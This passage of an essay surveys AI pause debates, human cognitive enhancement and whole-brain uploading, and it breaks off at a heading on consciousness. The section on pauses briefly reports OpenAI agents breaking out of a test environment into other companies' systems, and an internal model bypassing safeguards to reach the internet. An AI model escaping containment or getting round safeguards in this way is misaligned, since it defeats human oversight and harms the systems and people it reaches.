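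Nuclear power, like AI, has large peaceful benefits. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. The role of public fear in the decline elsewhere is disputed. In the United States, orders for new reactors had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. France and China kept their reactors, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas or import electricity, but a country that gave up advanced AI might find no substitute, especially in war.

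None of the four technologies offered a country with powerful rivals an advantage comparable to AI's. Nuclear weapons come closer, and *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) points out that nobody has used one in war since 1945. The states that still have these weapons have refrained from using them but have not given them up. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The world has survived those exceptions, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single exception to a ban on building it.

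### Calls and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect such a change if competition puts a company that stops alone at a disadvantage.

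The mood changed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI revealed the breach, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement has more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary, a more modest request than a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

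In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

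Governments were less enthusiastic about refusing AI. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

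On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

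Critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The article still says that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in October and a false disclosure would carry legal risk. The pause is also partial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continue, but Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security.

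Amodei wants Congress to make such measures compulsory. His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government control the pace of the most advanced development. At first, developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

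On the same day, OpenAI proposed a cap on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the cap to rise in steps as developers prove that their safeguards work. To measure progress, OpenAI would use perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. These details come from UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which adds that a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel unless a law provided for one. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

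### The case against refusal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He also thinks developers can build AI safely, and that AI will be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

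Lost benefits count more heavily against a permanent ban than against a pause. A ten-year pause delays a cure by up to ten years, which is terrible for those who die waiting, but a permanent ban might mean nobody ever gets it. A ban that allowed specialised medical AI would reduce the loss by an unknown amount. How the loss compares with the risk depends on whether developers can make AI safe without a long delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts they can do this more than he argues for it.

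Surveillance is a second drawback. Under MIRI's draft, governments would track chips and interview researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. But if algorithms keep improving, a lasting ban would eventually have to cover home computers, a step Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. A ban that began with data centres could then come to resemble Tegmark's "1984" scenario.

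Fauchet warns that voluntary limits on AI favour the companies and countries that ignore them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The temptation to race depends on how dangerous people think superintelligence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 by building a safe superintelligence first, while every country loses 100 if it proves catastrophic. If its rival holds back and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a country that races gains 4.5 on average, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the chance is 10%, it loses 1 on average and does better to hold back too. But if the rival will race regardless, the danger exists either way, and joining in at least gives the country a chance of winning.

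Governments that believe in the higher risk therefore have a reason to keep an agreement if they can check that others are keeping it too, while those that believe in the lower risk have a reason to cheat. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November, so persuading leaders of the danger may be harder than counting chips.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and he wants governments then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.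 This plan limits what the United States would lose by stopping alone, but it could also make the pause less convincing to China, which would know that the United States was ready to start again.

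## Enhancing human minds

A civilisation that restricts AI could still raise its people's abilities, and one that keeps building AI might do the same in the hope of keeping up with it. The main ways to try are drugs, embryo selection, gene editing, brain-computer interfaces, and using AI as an aid to thought.

### Drugs

Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise the activity of chemical messengers in the brain for a few hours. In *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of these drugs and found that modafinil improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by about 0.21. Effects of that size would equal two or three points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, but the trials tested skills such as memory and attention, not IQ.

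Even these gains may not carry over to hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers stimulants or a placebo in *Not So Smart?*, then had them try puzzles in which they chose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People worked harder on the drugs but chose their moves less well. A pill could reach millions of people within a few years, faster than any change to embryos could, but no drug available in 2026 has a large effect on healthy adults' thinking.

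### Embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without altering its DNA.

The average gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

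gain = m(n) × 15 × r ÷ √2.

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 appears because siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population. The term m(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos (about how many usable ones a typical IVF cycle yields), 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Doubling r also doubles the gain, but the score must then explain four times as much of the variation in IQ, because the share explained is r².

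The best-known projections of IQ gains from embryo selection come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. On that assumption, the best of ten embryos would be expected to score 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, above the average of its siblings. This assumes a predictor that ranks the embryos perfectly on the genetic differences in the simulation.

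Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, combined the genomes of real adults to simulate the embryos of 500 couples. They scored the embryos with an existing genetic predictor that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gave an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

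Predictors have improved since. Among siblings, one recent commercial predictor has a correlation of about 0.36 with scores on a short reasoning test, according to its developers. After correcting for the test's measurement errors, they estimate a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability. Applying the formula to all these cases gives the following gains.

| Predictor | Standard deviation among siblings, in IQ points | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
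|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues' predictor | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Recent commercial predictor | 3.8 to 4.8 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 5.8 to 7.3 |

A fair estimate for 2026 is therefore a gain of about five points from a typical IVF cycle and six or seven from ten embryos. This estimate is tentative because the developers keep their method secret and outsiders cannot reproduce the predictor.

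It is also close to the most that common genetic variants may allow. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the ceiling at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, because such variants explain at least a third of the variation in test scores. But some of that predictive power comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing among siblings. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* instead used a within-family estimate of 14% of the variation and got 6 points. The commercial predictor is below that ceiling before correction for test errors and above it afterwards, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rare variants, which common-variant scores leave out, could raise the limit.

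The average gain is also a poor guide to what any one family will get. Karavani and colleagues considered a case where parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos using a predictor that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95% of cases fall between 88 and 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average. They also compared predicted and actual height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven of those families, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

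Parents who also care about health have to give up some of the gain in intelligence, since the embryo with the highest score for intelligence seldom has the lowest risk of disease. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that selecting for one trait can also select for an unwanted one, and gives anorexia and autism as examples of risks genetically correlated with higher IQ.

Companies already sell embryo rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two companies that combine many disease risks into a single index of health or longevity, and some American firms also offer predictions of intelligence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still called the practice experimental and reported that most of the evidence for it came from models instead of births. Live Science (2026) found no agreed standard for how accurate a predictor must be before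 anyone uses it on embryos, and few requirements for companies to disclose the studies behind their services.

The effect on a whole population would appear slowly. IVF accounts for about one US birth in forty, so if every IVF child gained seven IQ points, the national average for that year's births would rise by less than 0.2 points. The effect among exceptional people would be larger, because a seven-point shift roughly quadruples the share of a group scoring above 145. Even so, that year's cohort would have only about 8% more such people, and they would not start work for over twenty years.

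### Several generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would avoid most of the wait between generations. Scientists would choose the best embryos from a group, turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom envisaged the eggs and sperm maturing in six months or less. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, their estimate for selecting the best of ten embryos, five rounds would add almost 58 points in about two and a half years. Real gains would probably be smaller, because selection reduces genetic variation and predictors become less reliable for combinations of genes that no living person has.

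No one has done iterated embryo selection in humans. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The children would also be less closely related to their parents than usual, which might put many couples off. A child conceived after five rounds of selection would still need two decades to grow up.

### Gene editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA, so unlike selection it isn't limited to the combinations of genes that the parents happen to produce. *Embryo editing* used data from 2015 to estimate that a variant with one of the largest known effects added just under half an IQ point. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take more than thirty edits, each where the embryo had the less favourable variant.

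Even the half point is optimistic, because genetic studies often identify a variant that is only near the one with the effect, and editing the wrong one would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks damaging other DNA or reaching only some of the embryo's cells. Since He Jiankui's announcement in 2018, nobody has shown that editing can make a child more intelligent. Preventive, an American company backed by Sam Altman and others, is researching edits to prevent inherited disease. If editing for intelligence ever worked, it would spread one birth at a time, as selection does.

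### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) distinguishes implants, which read signals more precisely but require surgery, from devices worn on the head. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain, though these were still at the research stage when the paper was written. Paralysed patients have used interfaces to control computers, wheelchairs and robotic limbs. People cannot normally move a cursor by thought, but so far the technology has mainly restored abilities lost to injury.

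Healthy people have much less to gain at present. Some Chinese schools tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, but researchers have questioned whether such devices do so reliably. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its device in only about twenty people by early 2026, all with serious disabilities. Implants can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage, and a paralysed patient may accept these risks more readily than a healthy person would. Each implant also requires an operation, which slows adoption. Unlike changes to embryos, however, implants could help people who are already adults.

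### AI as an aid to thought

A person with an AI adviser can write software or check a diagnosis that would otherwise be beyond them. Such advice has by far the largest effect on what people can get done in 2026, and it spreads as quickly as a company can release an update. But it may not count as enhancement. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancement, which changes how someone's body or mind functions, from tools that do the work for them. A calculator, for example, gives its owner the right answer without making her better at multiplication.

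AI can teach people as well as replace their effort, and which it does depends partly on how people design and use it. The difference shows when they later work without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish secondary school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without access, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

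### A generation against a few months

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Between the two models, the length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, grew roughly fifty- to sixtyfold. A child conceived on the day of GPT-4's release would have been about twenty months old when GPT-5 came out.

At that rate, task length doubles about every five months. Growth may well slow down, but even at a tenth of the pace, task length would double about six times in 25 years, growing more than sixtyfold. In the same period, embryo selection at today's accuracy would give one generation of selected children about five points each. Developers can also copy a better model to every user at once, whereas each enhanced child needs twenty years of upbringing and education.

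The usual conclusion is that enhancement alone will not keep humans ahead of designed AI. The figures show that AI would have to almost stop improving for biology to keep pace, but they cannot show when machines will overtake people at everything, because task length and IQ are different scales. Drugs and implants do not require waiting for a new generation, but neither offers a large gain yet. AI advisers improve as fast as AI does, but only because the AI does more of the work.

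Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments can slow AI development. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and they favour using the time to make people more intelligent. Their plan would not require enhanced humans to stay ahead of machines for ever, because they hope that much cleverer researchers could solve alignment before anyone resumed the work.

The halt would have to last for decades. Even if iterated selection worked in 2030, which is very unlikely, the first children would not begin research until about 2055. A halt with a 1% chance of being broken each year has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years and a 61% chance of lasting 50. Those odds would be worth having if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but the plan needs much larger gains than selection offers today.

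Cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) said it was unclear which effect would be larger. More intelligent people may be wiser and more careful, but work on powerful AI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. More brilliant researchers could therefore speed up the work on powerful AI more than the work on safety. A ban reduces this risk while it holds, although the same researchers could find algorithms that made the ban harder to enforce.

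### Merging with AI

If people cannot outpace machines, they might merge with them, as Altman proposed in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. In passages quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he guessed that humans would either be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge successfully. He argued that two species that both want to dominate will conflict, so everyone should be on one team. The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot.

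Musk reasons similarly about Neuralink. Altman also helped found Merge Labs, which is developing ways to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. Its technology is at an early stage.

Truthdig describes merging with AI as a form of human extinction, on the grounds that humans could share a species with AI only by becoming digital. That would follow if merging meant uploading, which Altman called the "full-on-crazy version", but a person with electrodes in her brain is still a living human. The argument for merging has a different weakness, which is that a merger changes only the people who take part and leaves every other AI as it was. If some of those AIs want the same things as humans, they will still be rivals, and merged humans can also fight one another.

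It is also unclear what the human half would contribute. As an illustration, suppose a project takes a human brain 100 hours of thinking, and a machine thinks a thousand times faster. If the brain does a tenth of the work, the project takes a little over 10 hours. If it does a hundredth, the project takes about 1.1 hours. A machine working alone finishes in six minutes. A faster connection saves time in passing messages, but it does not speed up the brain's share of the work.

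The brain's share of the work may be slow for reasons that a faster connection to a computer can't fix. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, while their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, a fast typist already conveys much of what she can think.

The brain could still supply the goals and veto bad plans, which would matter because the person would keep some authority over a more capable machine. But she would have to understand a plan to judge whether to veto it, and if she understood it, she could reject it with a keyboard instead of an implant. An implant might help the machine learn what she wants, but one that also stimulates the brain might change what she wants, and she would have trouble noticing.

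A person who merges with a machine could change from an enhanced human into the owner of a designed AI as the machine does more of the thinking, and no single operation would mark the change.

### An enhanced civilisation

Enhancement would probably reach people unevenly even if nobody tried to keep it from them. IVF is expensive and works less well for older mothers. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* noted that British law allowed embryo screening only for serious inherited diseases, while some other countries had no specific rules. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that genetic scores also predict best for people who resemble those in the original studies, and Carmi Lab says scores for height and IQ work considerably worse outside European populations. Even if tests became cheaper, fixing this would require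 studies of many more people from other populations.

Small differences could build up. If one group gained seven IQ points in every generation and its members mostly had children together, it could be as much as 28 points ahead after four generations, or about a century. Other people might rely on implants, and some would refuse any change. The groups could come to differ in intelligence, lifespan and how they communicate. They might stop regarding one another as equals, although becoming separate species would normally take far longer than a century.

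The pressure to build stronger minds would continue. Erler and Müller report that both the American and Chinese militaries have considered brain interfaces for faster communication and decisions. A country that enhanced its soldiers to gain an advantage would have the same reason to build better machines, and its enhanced scientists would be better at building them. A world classed as "enhanced humans, no one, open" would therefore probably be a stage on the way to designed AI unless people agreed to stop. Each generation would then have to maintain that agreement even though its children would be better able to get around it.

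## Uploading human minds

A human brain takes about twenty years to mature, and even the best implant doesn't make it think faster. A company could copy an upload in minutes and, with enough processors, run it many times faster than the original brain. Uploading might also let people outlive their bodies, provided the upload would really be the same person.

### Scanning, modelling and running

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the task into three steps. The first is to scan a brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Experts at the workshop that led to the paper thought each point in the images should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

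The second step turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It then has to estimate each cell's type and how strongly each synapse acts. The finished model is a database of parts, with rules for how each part changes over time.

The third step is to run the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a world convincing to every sense would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

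Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought, but it would require knowing which details to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some level of detail below which a brain's workings make no difference to its behaviour. They call this scale separation. If the brain is more like a turbulent fluid, in which small eddies change large ones, no such level exists and emulation will fail.

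### How much detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large modules down to quantum effects. The table gives their estimates for six. The last column shows when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier year assumes that prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later year assumes that they follow the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second | Earliest year |
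|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity as well | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
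| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The level 6 estimate divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. Each quantity takes about 1,000 operations to update, and the model updates them all 10,000 times a second, so it needs 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations a second. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not the stated 10¹⁸, but a factor of ten matters little when levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of millions.

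Most of the workshop's participants thought level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 sufficed.

Computers have since reached level 4, though not at that price. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. By that estimate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need up to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 2,600 terabytes. The true figures are probably higher, because human neurons tend to have more connections. For mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the links between processors a bigger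 obstacle than processing speed.

Evidence about how much detail is needed is less encouraging. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. A level 4 model of that worm would leave out those signals, and human brains use similar chemicals.

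### From the worm to the human brain

The number of neurons that researchers can map has grown enormously, but a whole human brain is still far out of reach.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | The whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 167,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
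| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |

Such a map is called a connectome. The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after fifteen years' work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed photographs. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain followed in 2024 and covered about 140,000 neurons in a female, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

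In 2026 researchers published two maps of the fruit fly that cover both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, from June. The second, from September, shows 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types in a male. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it took 44 person-years of work. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million person-years.

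The mouse sample, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

Automation is reducing the labour needed to map brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain could take 17 years, with human checking alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, describes a way to do it in about five years for $100 million in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Researchers would swell the tissue to twenty times its size so that cheaper light microscopes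 could image it. They would also label neurons in distinct colours and let AI do most of the tracing.

That would be about $1.40 a neuron. At the same price, a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion. A rich country could afford that once or twice, but hardly anyone could pay for it themselves. The unprocessed images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades. Expert forecasts of when digital minds will arrive vary widely, however.

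### Why a wiring diagram is not yet an emulation

A connectome shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It does not show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how readily each neuron fires, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Researchers can therefore use a connectome to work out some of the routes signals take, but not the overall pattern of brain activity.

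Simple brain models can still make surprisingly accurate predictions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain by giving every neuron the same properties. They set each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on the fly's connectome have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

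In March 2026 an American company, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had joined Shiu's model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes one of Eon's advisers, the brain preservation researcher Kenneth Hayworth, as saying he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

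Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain has been copied. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group got a model based on a worm's connectome to walk in a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about deep learning. The group had trained an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and a sufficiently flexible network can produce walking from almost any brain's signals.

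Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation with the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten. The language model is a simulation because it matches her output without reproducing what caused it.

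Recordings from living neurons could supply some of the information a connectome lacks. But nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely hard in mammals. They propose to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. If the rules do not carry over to humans, better microscopes and faster computers will not be enough. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick similarly identifies measurement, more than computing power, as the main limit on models of living patients' brains, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

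### The economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out the consequences of cheap uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. Labour is scarce, he notes, because people take so long to raise and train. If a company could make a trained worker as easily as a laptop, competition would push wages down to what a worker costs to run.

Suppose an upload earns $100,000 a year as an accountant and costs $1,000 a year to run. The first extra copy brings in $99,000 a year more than it costs, so someone will make it. Copying stays profitable until the wage falls to about $1,000 a year. If the number of uploads doubles every month, one upload becomes just over a billion (2³⁰) in 30 months.

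Demand might stop the copying sooner. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on accounting whatever the price, and a million human accountants share it. After 20 months there are about a million uploads as well, and the wage has halved to roughly $50,000. In the 27th month the number of uploads passes 100 million, and making another copy is no longer profitable. The uploads would have to enter other occupations to reach a billion.

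Human accountants would have left the profession long before pay fell to $1,000 a year, since nobody in a rich country can live on that. Customers would get the work for a hundredth of the old price, and owners of computers, land and power stations would collect much of the remaining gains. Hanson expects people with investments to grow rich and retire. People without them would depend on charity or the state.

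Employers would copy whoever did the job best, so Hanson expects most uploads to descend from fewer than a thousand people. He imagines a typical upload running about a thousand times faster than a human, in an economy that doubles every month or so. The era might last only a year or two, which the uploads would experience as a thousand years or more.

Critics reject several of his assumptions. The growth rate is among the weakest, because he extrapolates it from the few earlier times when growth sped up, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Energy could also hold growth back. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys about 1.1 kilowatts of continuous power for a year, whereas Frontier draws around 20,000 kilowatts. The illustrative case therefore assumes computers that can run a brain on less than a ten-thousandth of the power Frontier needs for level 4. Even then, a billion uploads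 would use about a third of the electricity the world generates today.

Hanson also assumes that engineers will be able to copy minds long before they can redesign them, so uploads would still fall in love and need holidays. If engineers could remove whatever does not help at work, employers would prefer the trimmed minds, and the population of uploads would gradually turn into designed AI.

Hanson's market also depends on permissive laws. A government could license copying or set a minimum wage for uploads, though it would then have to compete with countries that did neither. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, argued that buyers would choose the most docile people to copy and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson responds to worries about poverty by arguing that most people in history have lived near subsistence and many found their lives worthwhile. That is a reasonable point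 about poor people who are free, but it does not address Caplan's objection about slavery.

The assumption that looks most doubtful in 2026 is that uploads will arrive before designed AI that can do the same work.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three achievements that people tend to confuse. An upload might be able to do a person's job, have conscious experiences like hers, or be the same person. It could achieve the first without the others.

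Suppose a scan destroys a violinist's brain, and a computer then runs an emulation built from the scan. The upload remembers her concerts, misses her children and believes that it is her. Many philosophers hold that a person survives as long as her memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. On most versions of this view, she survives. Others hold that a person is a living animal, which would mean that she died when the scan destroyed her brain.

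Copying is a problem for the first view. If the computer starts two copies, each has an equal claim to be the violinist. But one could go on to play in Paris while the other gave up music, so they are two people, and she cannot be identical to both. It would be odd if she survived with one copy but died with two, since the second copy does not change the first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity, and a person can have that connection with two successors at once.

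Parfit's conclusion is harder to accept from the point of view of the person being copied. Suppose a new kind of scan leaves the violinist unharmed, and when she wakes up a doctor offers to kill her painlessly, since her upload is already running. She would surely refuse. A defender of uploading can say that her death would erase the ten minutes of experience she has had since the scan, which the upload lacks, but patients lose as much memory to sedatives without thinking that they have died. Her refusal suggests that most people want more from survival than Parfit thinks they need, though it does not prove that they are right to want it.

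Another proposal is to replace her neurons one by one with artificial ones over several months, while she stays awake and keeps practising. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) considers this the form of uploading a person is most likely to survive, since she never seems to die at any point. One could object that she might not survive the whole process even if no single replacement kills her, just as removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Gradual replacement would also be far harder than scanning, because engineers would have to work on billions of cells in a living brain.

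Whether an upload is the same person as the original matters less for a civilisation than for the individual. If everyone chose a destructive scan and the biological view of identity were right, every human being would die. That would be a terrible mistake for people who had expected to wake up, but the uploads would still speak their languages, keep their promises and remember their friends. They would carry on the civilisation much as grown children carry on after their parents.

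### Whether anyone is there

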